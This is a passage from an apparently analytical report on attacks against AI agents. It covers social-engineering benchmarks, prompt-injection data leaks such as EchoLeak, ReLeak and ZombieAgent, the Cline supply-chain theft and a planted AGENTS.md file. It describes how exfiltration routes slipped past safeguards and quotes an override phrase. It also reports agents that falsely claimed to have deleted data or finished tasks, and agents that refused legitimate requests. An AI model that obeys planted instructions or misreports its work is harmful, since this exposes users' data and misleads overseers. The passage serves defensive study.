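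The agents were right, but their reasons were weak. They checked the story by messaging the owner on Discord, using one of the accounts the email described as stolen. He replied that he was still himself, and they accepted this as proof, although a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as confirmation, even though both were relying on the same Discord account.

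Neither agent seriously considered that the email might be genuine. When the researcher offered other evidence of who he was, Doug replied that a stranger should not get to choose what counts as proof. Shapira and colleagues accept that reasoning, but point out that it would leave an owner who had really lost his accounts with no way to convince his own agents. Siding with the account was defensible, because an established account is better evidence than an email from an unfamiliar address, but the agents had no grounds for being certain.

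Doug and Mira also cooperated more usefully after a researcher asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although they ran on the same model and had the same owner. When they discussed the requests on Discord, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests and asked their owner how cautious to be. Caution can evidently spread through contact between agents, as the rigged constitution did from Ash to Jarvis.

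### What the agents lacked

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the lack of what they call a stakeholder model, a consistent picture of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with, whom its actions might affect and what it owes to each of them. Without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully. OpenClaw's instruction files name the owner, but the language model cannot verify that a particular message comes from that person.

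The agents also could not reliably recognise their own limits. They could install software and rewrite their own configuration, which Shapira and colleagues place at level four on the autonomy scale, but the paper rates their understanding at only level two. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, for example, it started two programs that would run forever and reported that the job was done.

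Agents also lost track of who could see what. OpenClaw can hide a model's reasoning from other people, but this doesn't help if the agent then posts the sensitive part in a public channel, as Ash did when it announced that it would answer the secret email privately.

This diagnosis describes the agents' behaviour; Shapira and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity. Some of what they observed suggests that the agents did not completely lack a stakeholder model. Ash told a suspicious stranger to take his requests to the owner, noticed the wrong account number, and obeyed the real owner at once when he intervened. The agents may have been able to tell owners from strangers, but stopped acting on the distinction under pressure or lacked the information to make it. Checking an account number can supply that information, but it does not help when an agent has already identified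 someone as a stranger and complies to make amends.

Several agents also reported success they had not achieved, most clearly when Ash claimed to have deleted the secret. *ClawSafety* (2026), which tests OpenClaw-style agents under controlled conditions, concludes that a safety audit can mislead if it relies on agents' own reports. Owners therefore have to check for themselves whether an agent has deleted something.

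Shapira and colleagues leave open who should be held responsible for the damage. For the email reset, the candidates include the researcher who asked for it, the owner who set no access limits, the developers of OpenClaw and the provider that trained the model.

### What the cases can establish

The researchers selected their cases and did not record every failed attempt, so readers cannot calculate even a rough success rate. *ClawSafety* treats the study as a source of failure types, to use alongside measurements of how often they occur. The evidence is also too uneven for a reliable comparison of the two models. The Kimi agents had the most dramatic failures, but Ash alone appears in eight of the sixteen cases and failed attempts, so it had far more opportunities to go wrong.

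The agents were also early prototypes. Their memory between conversations was unreliable, and Ash reset its whole email account partly because nobody had given it a delete function. OpenClaw's own security guidelines describe letting an agent communicate with several people as inherently insecure, although the software does not prevent it. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to criticise an unfinished product or to show that its faults cannot be fixed. A company that gave its agent fewer tools and a single, verified user would avoid several of these cases. It would not necessarily avoid the leak from Jarvis, which required only an agent that could read its owner's mail and reply to a stranger.

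### Measuring social pressure on newer models

Later researchers have tried to measure how often persuasion works. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than thirty apps, in which an agent handles things such as a user's payments, messages and travel. The attacker is another language model, GPT-5.4, which can only send messages. It poses as someone the agent might trust, follows a plan based on real fraud cases, and changes tactics when the agent resists. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information. The researchers consulted anti-fraud specialists when designing the tasks, 160 in Chinese and 160 in English.

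The table gives results for seven of the eleven models on the Chinese tasks. The last column shows how often, when the attacker used only persuasion, the agent claimed to have done something without using the tool for it.

| Model | Attack success, persuasion alone | Attack success, prompt injection added | False claims of having acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 64 |
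| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 195 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 212 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 287 |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, the models behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, gave in to persuasion at almost the same rate. When the attacker also inserted direct orders to ignore the safety rules, Kimi became much easier to manipulate, while Claude became harder, apparently because the orders alerted it to the attack. He et al. conclude that resistance to social engineering and resistance to prompt injection are separate abilities. That would help explain why Ash rejected more than fourteen fake authority labels but gave in to an aggrieved researcher.

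Language also made a large difference, so a model's score in one language is a poor guide to its safety in another. GPT-5.4's rate was 18.1% in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's was 52.5% in Chinese and 38.8% in English. GPT-6 has no English result because He and colleagues tested it only in Chinese. Across the models in the main comparison, workplace scams succeeded about twice as often in English as in Chinese.

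The agents rarely checked the attacker's claims. On the Chinese tasks, they verified on average about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent had no way of checking, for instance because it could not reach the user's family. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the agent's enquiries and confirmed the attacker's story, and the agent sometimes went ahead more confidently than before. Doug and Mira were vulnerable to the same trick when they asked a possibly stolen account whether it was stolen.

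He and colleagues also found that attackers often began with a trivial payment and then asked for larger ones, because agents judged each request separately and did not track the total. Ash's concessions grew in a similar way. Like Ash, the tested agents also reported things they had not done. Some claimed to have called the police when they had not used any tool.

Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt made attacks less successful but caused other problems. For GLM-5, another Chinese model, the attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 36.9%, while false claims rose from 187 to 221. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 0.6%, but it refused 55% of legitimate requests from real contacts, up from 45% without the instructions.

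The absolute figures depend heavily on the attacker. When He and colleagues had language models design the scams, the best of them succeeded against Qwen3-8B 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the scams people designed. A skilled human fraudster might do better still, and none of these tests involved real money.

Newer models seem to be more resistant, though they can still be fooled. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a related benchmark that also uses GPT-5.4 as an attacker, reports attack success rates of 11.7% against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash, with Chinese and English tasks combined. The tasks differ from those in *SEA*, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

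In another experiment, pressure hardly worked. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-service agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Simulated customers without that confirmation claimed authority, said that others agreed with them, cited sources or repeated the demand. Five of the seven models never made the change in 960 such conversations each, but still served at least 98% of the verified customers.

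The two remaining models, Ministral 3B and Ministral 8B, were small. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely made a forbidden change, but it turned away about half of the verified customers and falsely told another fifth that it had made a change. Repetition did not work on any model.

A model's general tendency to give in to users did not predict these results. In a separate test by Basta and colleagues, Llama 3.3 abandoned correct answers to exam-style questions in at least 96% of conversations when a user insisted on a wrong one, but it never broke the identity rule as a customer-service agent.

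Differences in the task probably explain much of the contrast with *SEA*. The customer-service agents had one clear rule, and they learned from a trusted message whether its condition was met. Their customers followed a script, and the researchers kept only scenarios that a model handled correctly without pressure, except for Ministral 8B, which handled none correctly. In *SEA*, the agent had to decide whom to doubt and how to check, against an opponent who adapted. Ash faced a similar problem when a stranger using the owner's name opened a private channel. This evidence suggests that social pressure is most harmful when an agent has to judge a person's authority from the conversation.

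Agents can also learn to look for signs that some scams lack. Mira identified the false owner partly by his urgency and his appeal to authority, and a patient, friendly impostor would have given it neither clue. *AgentPhishing* (2026) includes an experiment with scam emails that avoided both and relied instead on friendliness and the target's wish to be consistent. These emails scored higher than a baseline set of scams against GPT-5.4, but not against Claude Sonnet 5. Each batch contained only twenty emails, so the result is tentative.

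## How a leak happens: private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who tricks an agent still can't steal data if the agent has none worth stealing or no way to send it out. Willison's post appeared on 16 June 2025, five days after a security start-up disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that closely fits his description.

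### The three conditions

Private data is anything the agent can read that the data's owner would not show to the attacker. This includes mailboxes, files, the conversation so far and notes saved from earlier conversations. Willison points out that access to private data is one of the most common reasons to give a model tools.

Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered. An email from a stranger is untrusted. So is an entry in a company's customer database if a stranger typed it into a web form, even though it looks internal when the agent reads it.

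The ability to communicate externally is the hardest condition to recognise, because ordinary web features provide it. When a browser requests a page, it sends the server the full web address, which can contain almost any text. If an agent writes a link to the attacker's server and includes a customer's name in the address, the attacker learns the name when somebody clicks. An image doesn't even need a click, because the browser fetches it in order to display it. Forms and emails are more obvious routes, since they are meant to send information. Even looking up where a website is can leak data, because the lookup contains the site's name and may reach a server the attacker runs.

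The shopkeeper's mailbox meets all three conditions, since it holds private letters, accepts mail from anyone and can send replies. Removing the agent's ability to send email helps but isn't always enough. If the program that displays the agent's summary also loads images from the web, the summary can still leak an invoice.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the way out. Users who combine tools from different suppliers can't count on this, because no single vendor controls the combination. Many people combine tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Even a single MCP tool can provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted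 text and a way out. The one for GitHub could open private code, read public bug reports and publish proposed changes.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Copilot leak company data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account.

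The attacker sends an email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chat history for relevant material and fetches the attacker's email along with genuine company documents. Aim wrote the email to seem relevant to many different questions. People usually call such attacks "zero-click", which is accurate but slightly misleading, because the victim still has to use Copilot.

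The attack could then draw on anything in the context window, including the conversation, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The instructions in the email were for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information and put it in the address of an image.

Microsoft had safeguards at several points, and Aim got past each of them. A filter screened incoming text for prompt injection but missed the email, which read like a message to an employee. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, explains that a Microsoft service in effect carried the stolen data to the attacker's server. Aim also got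 Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it showed the user.

Copilot wrote an answer containing an image, and the data leaked when the browser loaded that image through Teams. Copilot did not need a tool for sending messages, so an owner who checks only the agent's list of tools would miss this way out.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, considered the response very slow, but said it took time to involve the right teams because the flaw was so new. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and that customers did not need to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*,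 Microsoft stated in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Aim knew of no victims either.

Outsiders can't easily check that assurance because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and customers may not be able to check it from their own records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature connected to a Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not appear in any log on the user's computer or their employer's network. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against real victims.

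### The same combination in other products

Researchers kept finding this combination in new products. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published demonstrations of attacks on the email app Superhuman, the writing tool Notion AI, Anthropic's office agent Claude Cowork and IBM's coding agent Bob. Capsule Security published its findings on Copilot Studio and Agentforce in April, and another firm, Zenity, reported another leak from Agentforce in September. The table leaves out Bob because PromptArmor's main finding about it was not a leak.

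| Product | Untrusted text | Data in reach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman (January 2026) | An email | Other emails in the mailbox | An image address that filled in a Google form |
| Notion AI (January 2026) | An uploaded document | The user's Notion page | An image |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | A file given to the agent | Files in the user's folder | An upload to the attacker's Anthropic account |
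| Copilot Studio (April 2026) | A form | Customer records | Email |
| Agentforce (April 2026) | A public sales-enquiry form | Customer records | Email |
| Agentforce (September 2026) | A public sales-enquiry form | Customer records | A lookup of a website's name |

Superhuman and Cowork both restricted where data could go, but Superhuman allowed images from a Google address and Cowork could contact Anthropic's own service. Anyone can create a Google form or open an Anthropic account, so data sent to an approved address can still reach an attacker. EchoLeak exploited a similar gap by sending data through Teams.

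The Notion case shows that asking for the user's approval can come too late. Notion AI's edits took effect before the user approved them, so the browser had already requested the image and sent the data by the time the user could reject the edits.

An attacker could make Bob download and run a malicious program if the user had allowed Bob to run some command without asking. The program could steal data or do almost anything else the user's account permits.

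Microsoft gave the Copilot Studio flaw a number in the public catalogue, and MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the official record. According to Capsule, Salesforce had neither requested a number nor issued a public advisory for the Agentforce flaw when Capsule published its findings. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce considered the way out specific to how the customer had configured the agent, and that Capsule disagreed.

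According to Claw Times, a site that summarised other outlets' reporting, Salesforce later said it had fixed the specific scenario and would by default require a person to confirm email actions. If so, the change gives some support to Capsule's side of the argument, because the vendor chooses the defaults even though customers can choose unsafe settings.

### Closing one way out at a time

Agentforce had already leaked data in a September 2025 demonstration known as ForcedLeak (Willison, 2025). Researchers got the agent to put customer data in the address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but the registration for one of those sites had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism called Trusted URLs, which was supposed to stop the agent from writing links to unapproved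 sites.

Zenity got past Trusted URLs in 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes how a stranger could submit a sales enquiry and wait for an agent to process it as usual. The agent then sent out company names and deal sizes through website lookups, which Trusted URLs did not catch. The attacker did not have to log in to Salesforce, and nobody had to click anything. Zenity noted that the same method could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce completed a fix on 18 August.

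Microsoft had a similar experience with Copilot. On 3 December 2026, the researchers who discovered EchoLeak, by then at the network security company Cato, disclosed three new leaks under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an unread email that Copilot fetched while answering a normal question, but the data left by different routes. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) explains how each one worked.

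One of them again used an image. The browser's rules restricted which sites it could contact, but a trusted Microsoft service made a separate request that those rules did not cover. Another used Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot had created and saved. One to eight minutes after the conversation ended, something on Microsoft's side contacted the links in the files. Cato thought this was probably an automatic link check. The user did not have to open the file, and may well have stopped using Copilot by then.

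The third leak came from the environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft describes this environment as cut off from the network, yet Cato observed code in it sending confidential data directly to an outside server. The restriction relied at least partly on settings that the code could change. A barrier in the network would have been more reliable, because code inside the environment cannot switch it off.

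Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Repairs have become faster, though. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft had fixed all of them by 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. The leaks still support Faisal's point that every new ability gives data another possible way out. Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code, and each ability needed its own protection.

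### Instructions that outlast the conversation

OpenAI also had to close a second way out after fixing ShadowLeak. The fix stopped ChatGPT from adding stolen data to a web address. In January 2026, Radware, the security firm that had discovered ShadowLeak, described a successor called ZombieAgent. Radware gave ChatGPT a set of complete addresses and could work out the stolen data from the ones ChatGPT opened.

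ZombieAgent could also persist in ChatGPT's memory, where ChatGPT can save notes about its user for later conversations. Radware showed that a file from an attacker could make ChatGPT save a rule that, whenever the user wrote something, it must first read a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it.

The rule would remain even if the user closed the conversation and deleted the file. The attacker could also send new orders by email, much as the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* could keep editing the rulebook that Ash had saved. OpenAI had tried to limit using memory together with connected apps such as email, but Radware found a gap in the restriction and reported it in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in December.

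Saved instructions make the three conditions harder to check, because they no longer have to occur in the same conversation. An agent might save an instruction from a stranger's file on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and follow it on Thursday, when it opens the company accounts in a conversation that seems to contain only trusted text. An owner who checked each conversation separately could conclude that both were safe. To be sure they were, the owner would have to know where every saved note came from, or stop the agent from saving notes while it handles material from outsiders.

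A false memory can also cause harm without a leak. Radware showed that an attacker could alter medical details in the notes, which might lead ChatGPT to give the user dangerous advice.

### Disagreements about severity

Vendors and databases usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

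*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or any action by the victim. The scoring formula shows how the scores can still differ so much. The table applies version 3.1 of the formula to a flaw that is easy to exploit over the network, requires no account and exposes a great deal of confidential data.

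| Further judgement by the assessor | Score | Flaws that received this score |
|---|---|---|
| The victim has to do something, such as click | 6.5 | SearchLeak (Microsoft) |
| The victim does not have to do anything | 7.5 | EchoLeak and SearchLeak (US database), Copilot Studio |
| In addition, the harm reaches beyond the faulty component | 8.6 | ReLeak's code environment (Microsoft) |
| In addition, the attacker can tamper with some data | 9.3 | EchoLeak (Microsoft) |

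SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that became public in June 2026, could expose emails, security codes and files after a single click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis, the data security firm that found the flaw, called it critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5, citing the need for a click. But vendors don't always give the lowest rating. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as much more severe than the US vulnerability database did.

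A flaw can have different severity labels even when its numerical score is not in dispute. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the Copilot Studio flaw as "High" under CVSS, with a score of 7.5, and as "Critical" on Microsoft's own severity scale.

These CVSS ratings do not measure how often the model obeys the hidden instructions, so a leak that works once in fifty attempts can score as high as one that nearly always works. The base score also does not reflect whether anyone has exploited the flaw. STAR Labs separately lists the Copilot Studio flaw as not exploited, with an estimated 1.4% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days.

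### Who confirms these findings

The firms that discover these leaks have a commercial interest in them because they sell security products or services. They include Aim, Capsule, Cato, PromptArmor, Radware, Varonis and Zenity, and Aim's report on EchoLeak recommends its own protective software. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), written for people who administer Microsoft's software, expresses instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but describes one of Zenity's demonstrations as "sobering". Zenity had built a replica of a customer-service agent designed by the consultancy McKinsey, emailed it hidden instructions, and received customer data in the reply. The replica shows that the platform allowed such a leak, but not that McKinsey's own agent would have leaked data.

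Claims to be first deserve particular caution. Ravia's report describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack on this kind of application that criminals could have used. Zenity Labs replied that researchers had known the techniques for one to two years, and its examples included a talk by its own technology chief. Willison (2025) had already seen the basic pattern in a dozen products, although EchoLeak extended it. Aim's claim that the victim did not have to point Copilot to a malicious document is easier to defend.

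The best confirmation that the flaws were real comes from the vendors, which would have little reason to patch a flaw that didn't exist or give it a score of 9.3. Other sources are less independent than they seem. The US database assigns its own scores, but normally without repeating the attack, and the academic study of EchoLeak draws largely on Aim's report. When Cato disclosed the three ReLeak flaws, the full public records for two of them had not yet appeared.

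None of these demonstrations proves that criminals have stolen data this way. However, a 2026 theft from the coding tool Cline shows that attackers do use text in public bug reports against agents.

### Does removing one condition stop a leak?

In principle, removing any one of the three conditions prevents a leak, at least one caused by an outsider. An attacker can't manipulate an agent that never receives the attacker's text, can't steal data that the agent can't reach, and can't read data that never leaves. But it is hard to be certain that a condition is absent.

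Vendors have mostly tried to remove the way out. EchoLeak and ReLeak show how easily they can overlook one, because data may leave through a browser, a link checker or some other program that the agent's developers did not write. Blocking all outside connections would be more reliable, but some agents are built to communicate with strangers. Zenity's replica, for example, was meant to answer emails, and it leaked data by answering one. Such an agent can still be safe if it can read only public information, or only the records of the customer it is answering.

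Limiting an agent's access to private data works even if the model is completely fooled, so it is the most dependable option where the task allows it. Ordinary file permissions are only a partial substitute. Tamilselvan notes that they can narrow what Copilot retrieves, but that a user's permission to read a document does not give Copilot permission to send it outside the company. In ReLeak, Copilot read only what the user was allowed to read.

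Untrusted text is probably the hardest of the three to exclude. A company could stop its agent from reading outside email, but the agent might still read a customer record that an outsider filled in, or a report containing text that an employee pasted from the web. Saved notes may also contain untrusted text that arrived weeks earlier.

An agent that meets all three conditions won't necessarily leak data, because it may ignore the instructions in the untrusted text. Willison says only that there is a "very good chance" it will follow them. Some models follow such instructions much more often than others, so the trifecta is more useful for identifying agents that could leak than for predicting how often they will.

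It also covers only theft. An agent that can delete files can destroy a company's work on a stranger's orders without reading anything private or sending anything out. Ash spread a false accusation without having to leak anything. Meta's Rule of Two, a later guideline for designing agents, therefore treats the power to change things as seriously as the power to send data.

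## What real attackers have done

The clearest known theft involving a manipulated agent happened in early 2026 at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. Someone stole a credential for publishing Cline's software and used it to release an altered version that installed a second AI agent on users' computers. The thief probably got in through an agent that Cline had set up to sort bug reports.

### The theft from Cline

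Cline is open-source, and its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone can file a bug report. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, that read each new report and wrote a first response. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes discovering that a stranger could word the title of a bug report to make the agent run commands of the stranger's choosing. He tested this on his own copy of the project, and Claude ran the commands every time.

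He reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. He tried three more times over the next five weeks, once by writing to the chief executive, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff deleted the wrong credential for npm, a public registry from which developers install software, and left the exposed one working. The management page they used to check their work showed no active credentials. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed the claim on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything. At 3:26 a.m. California time on 17 February, someone used the exposed credential to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline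 released a corrected version about eight hours later.

The altered version was identical to the previous one except that installing it also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Shapira and colleagues tested. Cline reports that the attacker delivered no malicious code and accessed no user data, and that the versions of Cline that run inside code editors were unaffected. It also states that OpenClaw poses no security risk, which understates the risk given how much access OpenClaw has by default. But OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model, and the altered package did not do that, so the unrequested copies were probably harmless unless people started using them.

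The attacker could have installed almost anything, and nobody has explained why they chose OpenClaw. Readers of the Linux news site LWN guessed that it was a joke, a publicity stunt or an attempt to inflate OpenClaw's installation numbers.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) gives the usual figure for the damage, about 4,000 downloads, quoting a blog by the company grith.ai. Cline's post-mortem gives no number. The figure is plausible because the tool had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight hours. However, automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so 4,000 downloads do not necessarily mean 4,000 developers' machines.

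### What Cline confirms and what others infer

Cline confirms that its bug-sorting agent was vulnerable to prompt injection and that a third party used an exposed credential to publish the altered package. In its post-mortem, Cline explains how an attacker could have used a bug report to steal the credential, but does not say that anyone did. Cline evidently believes this happened, since it presents the incident as an example of the dangers of giving agents broad access to tools. But the post-mortem includes neither the hostile bug report nor a log of the agent following one.

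Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with Cline's release process between 31 January and 3 February. Several nightly builds had failed in an unusual way typical of an attack tool that Khan had written and published. He calls the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says the actual entry point is unclear. He writes that the person who published the altered package was "presumably" the one who had exploited the weakness.

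Two other accounts, Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and the grith.ai blog, state as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the actor "reportedly" did so.

The inference is strong because the agent gave anyone on GitHub a route to this credential and was still running when the nightly builds began to fail. No published evidence points to a different route. The credential may still have leaked another way, or one person may have stolen it and another used it. If the thief took it during those failed builds, the theft happened about a week before Khan went public, so his disclosure did not cause it.

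### Why a bug report could reach the release process

Cline's agent sorted bug reports, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing one. The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web, although its job required little more than reading reports and replying. Cline concludes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the agent's machine.

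Cline had allowed the agent to read the project's code but not change it. However, the agent shared temporary storage with the process that built Cline's nightly test versions, and that process held publishing credentials that also worked for ordinary releases.

This case is harder to spot with Willison's three conditions than a leak from a mailbox. The agent read text from strangers and could communicate externally, but the only secret it could reach directly was the key to an Anthropic account. Someone checking the agent's own permissions could reasonably have concluded that it had little worth stealing. To spot the risk, they would also have had to check which other programs relied on anything the agent could alter.

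Two ordinary failures by Cline made matters worse. It did not act on Khan's report in the first few weeks of January, which would have removed the agent before the suspicious builds. In February, it failed to delete the right credential, which would have prevented the altered package from appearing. Cline has since removed its AI-based sorting and replaced its permanent npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a particular build. Its staff must now test that an old credential no longer works, instead of relying on a management page.

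### Malware that gives orders to an agent

Six months earlier, in August 2025, attackers had used coding agents for a different part of a theft. They released the poisoned packages that Docker describes, which were versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. A script in the packages used an installed coding agent to search for passwords. A month before that, someone had inserted an instruction to delete files into an official release of Amazon's coding agent Q.

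At Cline, attackers probably got in through the agent. At Nx, the malicious script was already running on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions, before it contacted the agent, so it could have searched the disk itself. Using the agent may have helped because a short request in plain English can produce a search suited to each machine. Security software that looks for familiar malicious code may also overlook such a request.

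The Nx attack is therefore good evidence that criminals will use a victim's agent, but weak evidence that agents obey text they are only meant to read. The script addressed the agent directly, as its user would, so its instructions would not have passed through a filter that checks emails and web pages. Even an agent that took orders only from its user's account would have had trouble telling the script from the user.

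### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious package. The agent was following a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Software projects normally use such files to explain their conventions, and coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code look for them in the folder where they start and treat the contents as rules for the job. This file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end somebody had described the malicious package as a tool the agent needed before it could begin.

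VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) cites Forever's own tests, in which a similar file got Codex to run the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Forever also reported that about half of its customers had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code alone had run more than 1,300 sessions there. Browsers save files to that folder by default, so it can easily contain something the user did not write or even read.

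These files are more dangerous than a hostile web page in one respect. Developers train agents not to treat a web page's contents as instructions, but they intend agents to obey AGENTS.md. The mistake is assuming that whoever wrote the file had the owner's permission. Training an agent to rank instructions by source won't help much if the program gives the file a trusted rank.

The reports disagree about how far the attack got. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), Forever said it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran and could not determine how the file had reached the computer. The title of *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) suggests a completed attack, and *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* (Trent, 2026) counts the case among attacks that "succeeded". The manipulation succeeded in that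 the agent tried to install the package, but on the available evidence the customer lost nothing.

It is unclear who the target was. An attacker might have placed the file on this computer deliberately, or spread it widely and caught one agent that a security firm happened to be monitoring. Forever sells such monitoring, which gives it a reason to publicise the case but also explains how it saw it. The package, at least, was real, and npm no longer offers it.

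Trent discusses the file alongside a fake Claude Code extension that appeared briefly in a marketplace for the code editor Cursor and opened a back door on developers' machines. That attack was serious, but it fooled the people who installed the extension and, as Trent describes it, did not manipulate an agent.

### Searching the web for planted instructions

The Cline and Downloads file cases were discovered individually, but researchers have also searched the public web for text planted for AI systems to read. Google published one such search, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, mostly in English.

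The researchers first searched for known prompt injection phrases, such as "ignore earlier instructions". Most of the matches were in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject or looked out of place. People then reviewed the results.

Many of the remaining instructions were pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions one that told AI assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Other instructions came from website owners who wanted summaries of their page to include useful context, or wanted assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Some instructions were meant to keep AI systems away, including one that sent them to a page that never finishes loading.

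Google classed a small number of the instructions it found as malicious. Some were meant to make the agent collect private data and send it to the author, and others to make it delete all the files on the user's machine. Google's example of data theft was apparently a website author's experiment, and Google considered the deletion instruction unlikely to work. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

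The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between the snapshots of November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The forecast may well be right, but the 32% increase is weak evidence for it, because it compares only two dates and Google does not say how many instructions it counted. The increase could amount to thousands of cases or a few dozen.

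### A second search with published counts

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the counts from a similar search. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After checking these partly by hand, they kept 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and discarded the rest, more than half of the matches, as tutorials and other harmless text.

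Planted instructions were therefore rare, appearing on about one page in 124,000 and about one host in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues then added material from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what these instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

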